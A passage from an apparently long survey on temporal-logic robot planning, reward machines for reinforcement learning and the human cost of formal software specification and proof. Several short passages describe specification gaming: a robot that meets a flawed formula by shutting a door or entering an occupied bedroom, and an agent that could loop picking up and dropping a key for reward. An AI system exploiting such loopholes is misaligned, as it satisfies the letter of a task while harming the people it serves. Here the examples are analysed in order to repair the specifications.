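The supermarket planner accepts only co-safe formulas, which a finite record is enough to satisfy. They can use "eventually" and "until" but not "always", so the bedroom rule G(s → ¬b) has to change. One substitute is (s → ¬b) U h, where h means that all the items are in the basket. This protects the sleeper only until the job is done, but it lets the planner look for a plan that ends instead of one that loops. GR(1) avoids the automaton altogether, if whoever writes the specification can fit the task into its fixed form.

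Once the logic is simple enough, handling a larger world can take more computation than handling the formulas. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) compares seven methods of adding LTLf constraints to standard planning problems. Of 210 runs, 179 produced a plan that passed an independent check, six timed out and 25 exceeded the 3-gibibyte memory limit. The paper's own method spent a small share of its time translating the formulas and most of it on grounding, which means writing out each general action, such as "pick up an object", for every combination of objects and places. But one rival method spent more than 100 seconds on translation in its hardest case.

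Signal temporal logic can express deadlines and distances. One common way to plan with it is to turn the formula into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. Tumova and colleagues note that the number of these variables rises with the formula's complexity, the fineness of the time steps and the length of the route. A longer mission is therefore harder to plan even when its formula stays the same.

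### Assumptions about everyone else

All these counts apply when only the robots act. When people or weather can also change the world, planning becomes a game against them, which usually requires larger deterministic automata. Whoever writes the specification must also add assumptions about the environment, because hardly any useful task is possible if the environment can do anything.

Suppose the items in task B are all in the kitchen. No strategy can guarantee to collect them if somebody might keep the kitchen door shut for ever. The author can add an assumption, with d for "the kitchen door is open":

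G d → (F c₁ ∧ … ∧ F cₙ ∧ G(s → ¬b))

A planner may now find a strategy. But if a child shuts the door for one minute, G d is false for the whole sequence, and the formula is true whatever the robot does. The robot could drive into the bedroom while someone sleeps there and still meet its specification. If the robot can shut the door, it can also satisfy the formula by doing that.

Two changes repair this example. The author can move the bedroom rule outside the implication, so that it holds whatever happens to the door. The author can also weaken the assumption to G F d, meaning that the door is open again and again. The robot can then wait outside when the door is closed, and a single closure doesn't cancel the guarantee. Both repairs require someone to think about how the assumption might fail. Tumova and colleagues mention methods that add assumptions until a strategy exists, but finding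 a strategy is not evidence that the assumptions are true of the house.

Physical disturbances raise a numerical version of the same problem. Tumova and colleagues explain that for an underwater vehicle, overestimating the currents can leave no feasible plan, while underestimating them might lead to catastrophic failure. They instead compute the strongest disturbance under which the vehicle can still complete its task, which an operator can compare with the conditions on the day. This is a sensible way to divide the work, though it still relies on someone measuring the sea and on a model of how the vehicle responds. Noisy sensors add further choices, such as how uncertain a robot may be about its position before it has to slow down.

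It is harder to set bounds on what people will do than on currents. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) uses temporal-logic formulas to specify the human's goal as well as the robot's. In its example, a robot and a person place objects on a grid. The robot must repeatedly reach arrangements in which at least four cells are full and no two objects touch, while the person wants a full diagonal. This approach works when the person has one stable goal that can be written in temporal logic. In a home with three residents and a dog, whoever writes the robot's specification would also have to write one for each resident and the dog.

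### What the newest planners enlarge

Planners from 2025 and 2026 mostly handle larger teams or larger missions. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) defines large scale as at least 32 agents and includes a demonstration with ten physical robots. Its program trains a generative model on the movements of a single agent, then samples paths jointly for all the agents, each of which can have a different specification. Thirty-two is far below the 200 robots of 2018, but the problems are hardly comparable because this planner produces continuous paths and has to prevent collisions in crowded spaces, while the earlier one moved robots between points on a given map.

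Other recent planners avoid handling the whole team at once. *Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization* (Vlahakis, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, 2026) adjusts one agent's path at a time and gradually raises the penalty for breaking the specification. *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) separates task allocation from motion planning. *Swarm-STL* (2025) converts a specification for individual agents into an equivalent one for swarms.

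Of the five dimensions, these planners increase the number of agents, the number of required events and sometimes the length of the mission. They take the list of propositions as given. *HULK* (2026) comes closest to relaxing that assumption, because its missions arrive while the fleet is at work and the number and location of their subtasks are uncertain in advance. But each mission is still a co-safe formula over a given set of propositions, and a task counts as done when all its subtasks are complete.

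Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) observe in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* that practical examples of synthesis for systems with chance outcomes typically involve simple tasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another. They attribute this partly to the cost of building automata and partly to the amount of sampling the guarantees require. None of the experiments described here involved a term like the "good order" of task C.

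## Do reward machines avoid the growth?

Unlike the planners in the previous section, a reinforcement learner doesn't need a map first, because it learns what its actions do by trying them. Reward machines let such a learner handle tasks with several stages, and they can make a task of a given size far easier to learn, but the number of states in the machine still grows with the task. Researchers have extended reward machines to limit this growth, mostly by storing the record of past events outside the machine.

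A reward machine over a set P of atomic propositions has four parts:

- U, a finite set of states, each standing for a stage of the task.
- u₀, the starting state.
- δᵤ, a rule that takes the current state and the set of propositions that are true now, and gives the next state.
- δᵣ, a rule that gives the reward for each move from one state to another.

Many versions of reward machines add an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for irreversible failure. A labelling function supplies the set of true propositions at each step.

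*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, an office on a grid of 12 by 9 squares. A robot must fetch coffee and take it to the office while avoiding certain squares. The reward machine has four states: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, delivered and failed. The robot earns 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else. A reward based on position alone could not describe this task, because entering the office earns 1 only if the robot has coffee.

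The learner therefore trains on pairs (s, u) of a world state and a machine state. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, it keeps a table of estimates Q(s, u, a) of the future reward from taking action a in that pair. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ and u′ are the new states, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The number γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The table has |S| × |U| × |A| entries. For the coffee task, this is 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 entries, although half of them belong to the two end states, where the robot has nothing left to decide.

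### Why showing the machine to the learner helps

Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced reward machines in 2018, together with a learning algorithm called QRM. An ordinary learner has access only to the reward it receives, whereas QRM has access to the whole machine and can compute the reward the same step would have produced in every other state of the machine. Each step in the world therefore gives |U| updates, one per machine state. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. It receives no reward, but the same step with coffee in hand would have produced a reward of 1, so QRM updates that entry as well. The robot can thus learn how to deliver coffee before it has ever found the coffee machine.

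Toro Icarte and his co-authors proved that QRM converges to an optimal policy, a best possible rule for choosing actions, when it stores its learned values in a table. Methods that learn each stage separately have no such guarantee, because a robot that always walks to the nearest coffee machine may end up far from the office. The 2018 experiments showed this difference in two grid worlds. In a third, continuous world, a neural-network version of QRM found better policies more quickly than the stage-by-stage methods.

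A reward machine can also reward partial progress. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, which requires wood, stone and iron first. The agent made little progress when it was rewarded only for the diamond, but it consistently completed the whole sequence when a reward machine also rewarded the earlier stages. When they trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once, it did well only if it received a description of the current stage as well as the intermediate rewards, because it could not otherwise tell which stage it was in.

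Learners often fail to work out the stage by themselves. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), a learner chose about half of the input symbols for an automaton it could not see, and was rewarded only if the sequence ended in an accepting state. One task was to finish with an even number of 1s. A weak learning algorithm scored 67 per cent of the best possible result, the same as random play, and five times as much training did not help. A stronger algorithm reached about 80 per cent. But the same network tracked the hidden state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the right answers.

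Allchin also tested counters that start again after k steps. The stronger algorithm picked up most of the recoverable information about the state for k = 2 and 3, but only about a third for k = 11. Among automata in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, learners failed to pick up the state in 86 of 103 cases. A light switch is one such automaton, since a press turns it off if it is on and on if it is off. The failure rate may not apply to errand lists, which lack this property because collecting an item twice has the same effect as collecting it once. Allchin did not test a learner that could see the automaton.

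*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to help supply the rewards. On a grid, the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. The agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time when the model judged progress on the whole task, and 14 per cent when it judged only final success. The agent always succeeded when the model only identified which objects the agent had reached and a reward machine tracked the order.

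### Where the states come back

The machine for an errand list is the automaton from the second section with rewards attached, so n errands in any order still need 2ⁿ states. For a robot in the coffee task's office, with 108 squares and four actions, the table grows like this:

| Errands | Machine states | Table entries |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, fixed order | 11 | 4,752 |
| Ten, any order | 1,024 | 442,368 |
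| Twenty, fixed order | 21 | 9,072 |
| Twenty, any order | 1,048,576 | 452,984,832 |

With QRM, the robot may need few extra steps, because each step in the world updates an entry for every machine state. But with twenty errands that can be done in any order, its computer would have to make more than a million updates after each step.

A neural network can replace the table and apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Creus Castanyer and colleagues attach an instruction to each machine state and give the network a numerical encoding of that instruction. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, so practice at one helps with the other. In their demonstration, an agent solved a new task made of familiar steps without further training. This reduces the learning needed, but the machine stays the same size.

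Sometimes what the robot has done can be seen from the environment, so the machine does not have to record it. For example, collected items might stay in a basket that the robot can see. But S must then contain separate states for every possible set of items in the basket, so the factor 2ⁿ has only moved from U to S.

The published experiments mostly stay well below these sizes. One of the harder tasks in *RM-VLM* is to visit six objects in colour order, the two red ones first, then the two blue, then the two green. This task has ten stages of progress, plus one for failure, but would have 64 stages of progress if the objects could be visited in any order.

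Counting causes a different problem. No finite-state machine can check that a robot brought back as many chairs as it took out, unless someone caps the number. With a cap of N, the machine needs at least N + 1 states to store the count.

### Machines that call other machines

In 2023 Daniel Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. This saves states when a task repeats a routine. If every machine calls the one below it twice, ten levels of small machines can replace a single flat machine with about a thousand states. In their experiments, learners converged faster with a hand-built hierarchy than with the equivalent flat machine. The researchers could also learn some hierarchies from data when the flat version was too large to learn.

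The reduction depends on subtasks being repeated or nested. A top-level machine that may call twenty different errands in any order must still record which ones it has called. Treating each call as a separate subtask also brings back the nearest-coffee-machine problem, since the best way to finish one subtask may leave the robot badly placed for the next.

First-order reward machines, which Leo Ardon and colleagues proposed, shorten the conditions on the transitions. To require that every cup is in the sink, an ordinary machine needs a proposition for each cup, while a first-order machine can use ∀x (cup(x) → sink(x)), which stays the same length however many cups there are. Ardon and colleagues learned such machines for tasks on which methods for learning ordinary machines failed. The labelling function has to do more, because it must find every cup and determine where each one is. If the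 condition concerns the past, such as "the robot has visited every room", some other part of the system has to record which rooms the robot has visited.

### Counters and stacks

Counting reward automata, which Bester and colleagues introduced in 2024, add counters to a reward machine. One counter is enough for the chair example. With two or more, the automaton can express anything a computer can compute. The description is short, but the learner still has to act on the counter values, so its table grows with the number of possible combinations of those values.

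Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to the reward machine instead. A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. It suits tasks that involve undoing earlier steps in reverse order, such as walking through a maze to a treasure and returning by the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it on the way out.

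There are up to 4ⁿ possible paths of n moves in four directions, or 1,048,576 for ten moves. A learner that sees the whole stack must handle all of them. On the way back, though, only the last unreversed move matters, so a learner that sees just the top symbol has four cases. Showing the learner the top k symbols multiplies the size of the table by about |Γ|ᵏ, where Γ is the set of stack symbols, however long the task lasts.

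Counters cannot always match this. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for one task of this kind, checking that the second half of a sequence mirrors the first, the number of counter values any counting automaton needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Each possible first half must produce a different value, just as each set of registered codes did for the keypad in the second section.

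The maze experiments used 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids. The learner that observed only the top stack symbol solved all three. The one that observed the whole stack solved only the smallest, as did a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning. A counting automaton with QRM-style updates solved none, partly because it needed exponentially many updates. The comparison put counting automata at a disadvantage because they had to encode the path as one large number, built up by repeated additions, and a time limit probably cut some episodes short. On a task that only required counting, the counting automaton with QRM-style updates did about as well as the top-symbol learner.

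Stacks can also help a learner handle longer tasks than it practised. Some agents trained on four deliveries learned to complete eight. But the designer has to know that the top few symbols of the stack are enough. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for this, but it compares the values of all full-stack states, so the designer must solve the large problem before using the small one. And in their version of the maze with several treasures, the agent receives a special signal when it has found them all, so the environment tracks part of the agent's progress.

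### Moving time into the events

A third approach keeps the machine finite and makes its propositions richer. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) note that translating temporal logic into reward machines typically produces large automata. They use signal temporal logic formulas directly as events. A separate monitor evaluates each formula and passes only the result to the machine.

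In one of their tasks, a cart balances a pole while moving first to region A, on the left, and then to region B, on the right, where it should stay. It receives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some trained agents reached A and stayed on the left, collecting 2 per step. The researchers added a second small machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. An ordinary machine would need a chain of about 300 states to count those steps. All ten training runs with the extra machine reached a total reward of around 3,000, while some runs without it remained around 800.

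Another experiment tested agents on picking up a key and opening a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, an agent with a three-state reward machine and temporal-logic events earned an average reward of 0.98, while a standard learner with neither earned 0.20. On a 7 × 7 grid, both scored 0.97. Because the standard learner also lacked the reward machine, the gap on the larger grid doesn't show how much the temporal logic contributed.

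The monitor has to store recent history, and someone has to choose its regions and time limits. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend formulas with short time windows for events, because it may not be known whether a formula with a long window is true until the episode is nearly over.

### Who builds the labelling function?

In many of these experiments, the labelling function is a few lines of code that read the simulator's variables. A household has no such variables, so someone must build a detector for every proposition, and the detectors' outputs are sometimes wrong.

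Small error rates matter because machine transitions are often irreversible. If a detector falsely reports "coffee" on 2 per cent of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. After a false report, the machine is in the coffee-in-hand state even though the robot's hands are empty.

The usual remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state. In an example from Parac, Nodari and colleagues, the robot steps onto the coffee square and the detector gives a 65 per cent chance that coffee is there. The program then assigns 0.65 to "coffee in hand" and 0.35 to "no coffee yet", and the learner uses both numbers to choose an action.

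To measure how much this helps, Parac and Ardon flipped 2 per cent of the labels at random in their grid world. On the six-object task, success fell from 99 to 55 per cent when the program treated every label as correct, and from 98 to 79 per cent when it kept probabilities. On a task with objects to avoid, success fell from 95 to 70 per cent when it treated every label as correct, and from 95 to 85 per cent when it kept probabilities.

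An experiment in a simulated robot scene used the vision-language model as the labelling function. For the task of closing a drawer and a window and locking both, the success rate was 97 per cent with perfect labels. With the model's labels, it was 53 per cent when the program kept probabilities and 16 per cent when it treated every label as correct. The model was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer or window. On the other three tasks in that scene, the version that kept probabilities did as well as the one with perfect labels.

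These corrections need further inputs. Parac and Ardon estimated each detector's error rates from recordings with known correct labels. They also used descriptions of physical constraints, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. These descriptions rule out some false detections, but they have to be correct. The calculation grows too, since the full matrix that updates the probabilities has |U|² × 2^|P| entries. For ten errands in any order, with one proposition each, that is about 1.07 billion entries.

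### Learning the machine from data

If a reward machine is hard to write, a program can try to infer it. Parac, Nodari and colleagues search for a small machine that accounts for which episodes succeeded, failed or stopped without doing either, and they search again when its predictions fit badly. Agents using these learned machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones, even though the labels were noisy. The method assumes that the environment signals success and failure without error, so someone must have already programmed a test for the finished task.

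*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers both the labelling function and the machine from an expert's behaviour. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. Each such pair of histories rules out some candidate machines, and a logic solver searches for a machine that fits all the pairs.

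On a 4 × 4 grid with four rooms to patrol in order, the researchers recovered the correct four-state machine and the correct grouping of squares. Using every history of up to nine steps produced 414 million informative pairs, which took up 24.76 gigabytes. A second method chose pairs that would split the remaining candidates roughly in half. It needed about 292,000 pairs and 0.147 gigabytes, and cut the running time from about two hours to one. In 30 trials, its better setting found the right answer about 97 per cent of the time.

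The general guarantee requires histories of up to |S| × u² steps, where u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. This comes to 256 steps for the patrol task, far more than the nine used, and nearly 17 million for ten errands in any order on the same small grid. The method also assumes direct access to the expert's policy, including how likely the expert is to take each action after each history. A person who can already do the job could be the expert, but the program would have to estimate those probabilities from recordings.

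Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, trained a neural network to find both the symbols and the transitions from images or positions, using only rewards as feedback. It generally outperformed a network with ordinary memory and did about equally well with room for five states or thirty. But the researchers told it the true number of symbols, five, and measured reward rather than whether the learned automaton was correct.

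### Generating the machine with a language model

A language model can write a reward machine from only a description of the task. Parac and Ardon had Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model, write propositions and machines for twelve tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine behaved exactly like the expert's. The six failures were all malformed machines, which a program can detect. Given the expert's propositions, the model succeeded every time. However, the tasks were short and their descriptions precise. The researchers also trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so the success rates reported above don't measure how well agents learn from the generated ones.

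*ARM-FM* did train agents on generated machines. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the states, the rewards and the Python code for the labelling function, and a second model criticised the drafts. Of the seven groups of tasks, three needed human help:

- In a task with a locked door, the first machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up. A person pointed this out.
- In a task with many rooms, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
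- In robot manipulation, agents learned to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A person rescaled the rewards without changing the events.

Open models also wrote reward machines for 1,000 further tasks, and larger models did better. Only another language model judged whether those machines were correct, so the result is weak evidence of the absolute error rate.

Two of the three repairs concerned the rewards, which a logical formula does not contain. If picking up a key earns 0.1 and dropping it carries no penalty, an agent can collect reward forever by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. The repaired machine deducts 0.1 for dropping it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop through the machine yields a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything an agent could collect without finishing.

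In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing rewards for the transitions by using an automaton to rank pairs of attempts. The ranking depends first on how many steps each attempt completed in the right order, then on how close it ended to the next step. A program learns a reward from these rankings. The designer still has to choose a measure of distance, but doesn't have to tune the exact size of the scores because only their order matters.

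### Two limits that better machines do not remove

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, in environments with finitely many states. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the paths an agent might take, and found examples of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

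Suppose a robot always passes two junctions, and its owner accepts left at both or right at both, but not a mixture. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make left and right equally good at each junction, so left followed by right is optimal too. Adding a machine state that records the first turn solves the problem, because the reward at the second junction can then depend on that turn. Abel's result therefore applies to a fixed set of states, and a reward machine enlarges that set, which also makes the table larger. A reward machine doesn't help when nobody can say which behaviour is acceptable, a problem discussed in a later section.

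The other limit concerns how much experience a learner needs. A standard guarantee is that the learner will probably get close to the best possible policy after a number of trials that depends only on the size of the environment and the required accuracy and confidence. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin (2022) proved that this guarantee exists only for formulas whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. That excludes F t, "the cup is eventually on the table", and G F o. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know the probabilities in its environment or any lower limit on them.

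Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, each with a door at the end and no way back. One door never opens. The other opens with probability p at each push, so a robot that keeps pushing it will almost surely get through. The robot can practise in both corridors before committing to one. But for any number of practice pushes N fixed in advance, p could be far smaller than 1/N. The robot would then probably have seen neither door open, and would have to guess which corridor to take.

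A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has 100 pushes and p is one in a million, it will almost certainly fail in either corridor, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers its chance of success. Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value. In both cases the learner's guarantee applies to a different task, in which the cup must reach the table soon, and someone has to decide how soon.

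## How much human work does a specification take in industry?

Engineers who verify real software have to write the specification themselves, and some of them recorded how long it took. Published figures often combine the time spent on specification, code and proof, which hides that the proof took far longer than the specification.

### seL4 and the cost of the proof

The best-documented project is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. Its developers used Isabelle, a proof assistant, to prove that the C code does only what a specification allows. People supply the argument, and Isabelle checks every step. Donaldson (2026) reports 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. The specification, which describes what each call to the kernel should do, has about 4,900 lines. The proof therefore has about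 19 lines for each line of C and about 34 for each line of specification.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who led the project, reported the effort in 2009:

| Part of seL4 | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 165,000 | 11 person-years |
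| Reusable proof tools and libraries | not counted separately | 9 person-years |

The last two rows add up to the 20 person-years that *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verified software, reports for the initial proofs. By 2014, after further proofs, the specifications and proof scripts had grown to 480,000 lines.

Four months is about 3 per cent of the 11 years, but that figure understates the work of deciding what the kernel should do. The team settled much of the design while writing the prototype. It also had to find and state more than 150 invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation must preserve. That work is listed as proof in the table.

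Changes to the kernel also took a lot of work. After finishing much of the proof, the team added reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions that let a program answer whoever called it. Donaldson reports that re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year because the feature, though small, broke invariants that many other proofs relied on. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979, arguing that verification might suit a program that stays the same, but that real programs keep changing and nothing makes the second proof easier than the first. The seL4 team did keep its proof up to date, so the prediction was too pessimistic about what is possible, but a person-year for one feature supports their point about the work involved.

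The proof is also longer than the specification in CompCert, a verified C compiler. Donaldson divides its 42,000 lines into 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 that define the meaning of the languages it handles, and 32,000 for the proof. The language definitions serve as the specification, so the proof is eight times as long.

Anthony Hall argued in 1990 that formal methods don't require highly trained mathematicians, because the mathematics needed for specifications is easy and most of the work is writing them. Donaldson, however, found that specifications are harder to write than Hall suggests and that proofs are a major part of the work. The seL4 figures support Donaldson about proofs. They are less informative about specifications, because experts wrote the seL4 specification for a kind of program they already understood well.

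### Tokeneer and the cost of the specification

Tokeneer gives a more direct figure for the specification. The US National Security Agency commissioned the system to find out whether a company could build highly secure software with formal methods at a reasonable cost. Its ID station checks a person's fingerprint and security token before unlocking the door to a protected area. The British company Altran Praxis specified the station in Z, a notation based on set theory, in a 117-page document of formulas and explanation. A separate 11-page document sets out the security properties.

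Writing the Z specification and arguing informally for its properties took 233.5 hours, or about six working weeks for one person. The whole project took 260 person-days and produced about 10,000 lines of code in a version of the language Ada, so this work was about an eighth of the total. The published figure doesn't separate the specification from the informal proofs.

Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification*, later translated the Z text into {log}, a language whose programs are also logical formulas. The {log} software then proved 523 statements about the translation in 851 seconds. They estimate that the translation and proofs took between 40 and 120 hours, depending on the engineer's experience. They started with a finished specification, in which somebody else had already decided what the station should do, so the estimate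 doesn't show that formal proof now takes less work than informal argument.

The choice of language also affected the work. The most important security property concerns what must have happened before the door unlocks, such as a successful fingerprint check. This involves a whole sequence of states, but Z relates the state before an operation to the state after it. The Praxis team acknowledged that its formula did not fully capture the property. Cristiá and Rossi partly made up for this by proving extra statements about how the station can reach each stage of the entry procedure. Linear temporal logic would have suited this property better because it describes sequences directly, but it has no convenient way to describe the certificates and keys that take up much of the Z document.

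### Cheaper verification and narrower promises

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that searches for most of the proof, and the programmer adds hints where it gets stuck. Faria and Abreu (2023), in *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment*, wrote ten textbook programs in Dafny. The programs contain 403 lines of ordinary code, 168 lines of tests, 290 lines of specification and 361 lines of hints, which are the handwritten part of the proof. That is about 1.2 lines of handwritten proof per line of specification, compared with 34 in seL4.

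Individual programs varied widely around the average. Integer division needed two lines of specification and two of hints. A program that finds a route crossing every link of a network exactly once needed 66 lines of specification and 115 of hints for 32 lines of code. For topological sorting, which puts tasks in an order that respects their dependencies, the core algorithm fits in six lines, but Faria and Abreu had to write seven supporting lemmas (smaller results used in a proof). They found manual proof work hard to predict. They did not measure hours, because the time depends heavily on the user's experience.

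Another way to save work is to prove less. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) checked single functions of small operating systems for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, for inputs up to a fixed size. The median proof covered 185 lines of C and took 72 minutes to develop. At that rate, code the size of seL4 would take about 56 hours. Most of the difference between this and seL4's 11 person-years comes from the property being proved. Memory errors are the same in every program, so nobody has to specify what each function should do.

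Researchers at France's cybersecurity agency proved a similarly limited property of a program that reads X.509 certificates, which websites use to identify themselves. They took five calendar months to write the program and prove that no input could cause a runtime error. This figure can't be compared directly with Tokeneer's because it doesn't account for the number of people or the hours they worked.

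For C programs like this one, engineers usually write a contract for each function, stating what the function requires and guarantees, and an invariant for each loop. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is laborious. If a function's contract guarantees too little, its own proof may succeed while the proof of a function that calls it fails. Repairing the caller's contract won't help, because the fault is in the contract of the function being called.

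### Amazon's experience

Amazon's engineers limited the effort by specifying their designs without proving the code correct. They used TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next, and ran a model checker on small versions of their designs. Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported in 2015 that engineers from entry level to the most senior had learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks. Their specification for part of the DynamoDB database had 939 lines and helped them find three bugs. One bug required a sequence of 35 steps to trigger, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to find.

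Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai described a more mixed experience in 2025. Many engineers had found TLA+ notation hard to learn, and Amazon had added P, a language that describes a system as state machines sending messages to each other, which is closer to how Amazon's programmers already think. Amazon also used lighter methods such as simulation and randomised testing. The early TLA+ users were probably unusually keen, since some learned it in their own time. That would explain why the two accounts differ, and it would make two to three weeks too low an estimate for a typical engineer.

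Where Amazon did prove code, maintenance became a problem. Donaldson cites reports from its Dafny projects that verified code sometimes stopped passing the verifier after a small, seemingly unrelated edit. Even renaming something can change how the verifier's automatic search proceeds. In the software that decides who may access what, this problem grew with the amount of code until it delayed releases.

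### How proof size grows with the statement

Researchers have measured one general relationship between the size of a specification and the work that follows from it. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), analysed seL4 and the two largest software proofs in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. These contain 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof. The researchers measured a statement by the number of definitions needed to write it out in full, and its proof by the number of lines, including the lemmas it depends on. They found that proof size grows roughly with the square of statement size:

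p ≈ c × s²

Here s is the size of the statement, p is the size of the proof, and c is a constant that differs between projects. In 2014, Mark Staples and colleagues found that effort grows linearly with proof size in nine projects connected with seL4. Together, the two results imply that effort also grows with the square of the statement's size.

Suppose a statement that uses 100 definitions needs 2,000 lines of proof. A statement that uses 300 definitions would need about nine times as much, or 18,000 lines. The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, the smaller proof would take one person about seven weeks and the larger one about 14 months.

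Three separate statements of 100 definitions each would need only 6,000 lines. One possible reason is that a proof has to deal with interactions between parts, and the number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of parts. This would favour splitting a specification into independent pieces, as the hierarchical planners do. But the study compared existing lemmas and did not test the effect of splitting statements.

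Quadratic growth is much milder than the exponential growth of automata, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases with one argument.

The relationship holds only on average. In *AutoSpec* (2026), where an AI system wrote the proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems accounted for 48.5 per cent of all proof steps, and most of these theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants. Code length is also a poor guide to proof length. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the proof about one 55-line program was 1,167 lines long, while the proof about a 67-line program was 336. The longer proof had to relate two runs of the same program to each other.

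The quadratic relationship has two larger limitations for open-ended tasks. First, it predicts the size of a proof from an existing statement, so it can't be used to estimate the work of writing that statement. Second, researchers tried to make predictions from an earlier stage, using the user manual to score each seL4 function on a standard measure of functionality. They found no significant relationship between the scores and the size of the specification or the code.

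The other limitation is that all the projects are closed software tasks, in which people broadly agree what the program should do and the definitions are mathematical. The data therefore can't show whether the human work grows in the same way when a task gains exceptions or agents, or when somebody first has to define a term like "good order".

### Specifications change while people prove things

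The process engineers follow is also messier than project totals suggest. In *What's in a Proof?*, Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 18,000 editing events from eight experts at Microsoft Research, six of whom design or maintain the languages they were using. Four worked in F\* and four in Verus, languages in which programmers write code and proof together. The tasks were small, such as binary search or finding the elements that two lists share, and sessions lasted about 90 minutes. Even so, three attempts failed. The two F\* experts assigned to binary search, a standard tutorial exercise, took 45 minutes on average.

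The F\* experts spent 55 to 65 per cent of their time on specification and proof, 20 to 40 per cent on the code, and 10 to 20 per cent on testing. The study could not separate specification from proof in F\*. The Verus experts received working code, so they had to write only the specification and proof. They spent around 60 per cent of their time on the proof. Specification took most of the first quarter of a session and about 10 per cent of each later quarter.

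Some of these later edits corrected mistakes that the proof had exposed, and others made the proof easier. One expert tried to give the specification the same structure as the code, because that generally simplifies the proof. Another spent most of a task on what looked like a simple property of part of a list, then restated it with "for all", which worked immediately. Jain and colleagues also cite a month-long study of users of the proof assistant Coq, in which more than 75 per cent of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications.

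The hours in a project's records don't divide cleanly into specification and proof. Part of the 11 person-years on seL4 went into working out what to state. If someone changes a specification to make a proof succeed, it may no longer match what the client wanted, so somebody has to check it again.

Jain and colleagues link early work on the specification with success. In F\*, both sessions with the most early specification work succeeded, with a median time of 22 minutes. Of the three sessions that relied on running the verifier very often, two succeeded, with a median time of 24 minutes. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, and people who understand a problem well may simply find it easier to write the specification early.

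### How much of the surroundings to describe

Even for a small change to a program, an engineer has to decide how much of the surrounding system to specify. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used AI to write formal specifications for 500 real bug fixes in Python projects, each in three verification systems. One fix adds a single line to Django, a framework for building websites. When a program deletes an object from a database, Django should clear the object's identifier in the program's memory, but before the fix, one route through the code did not.

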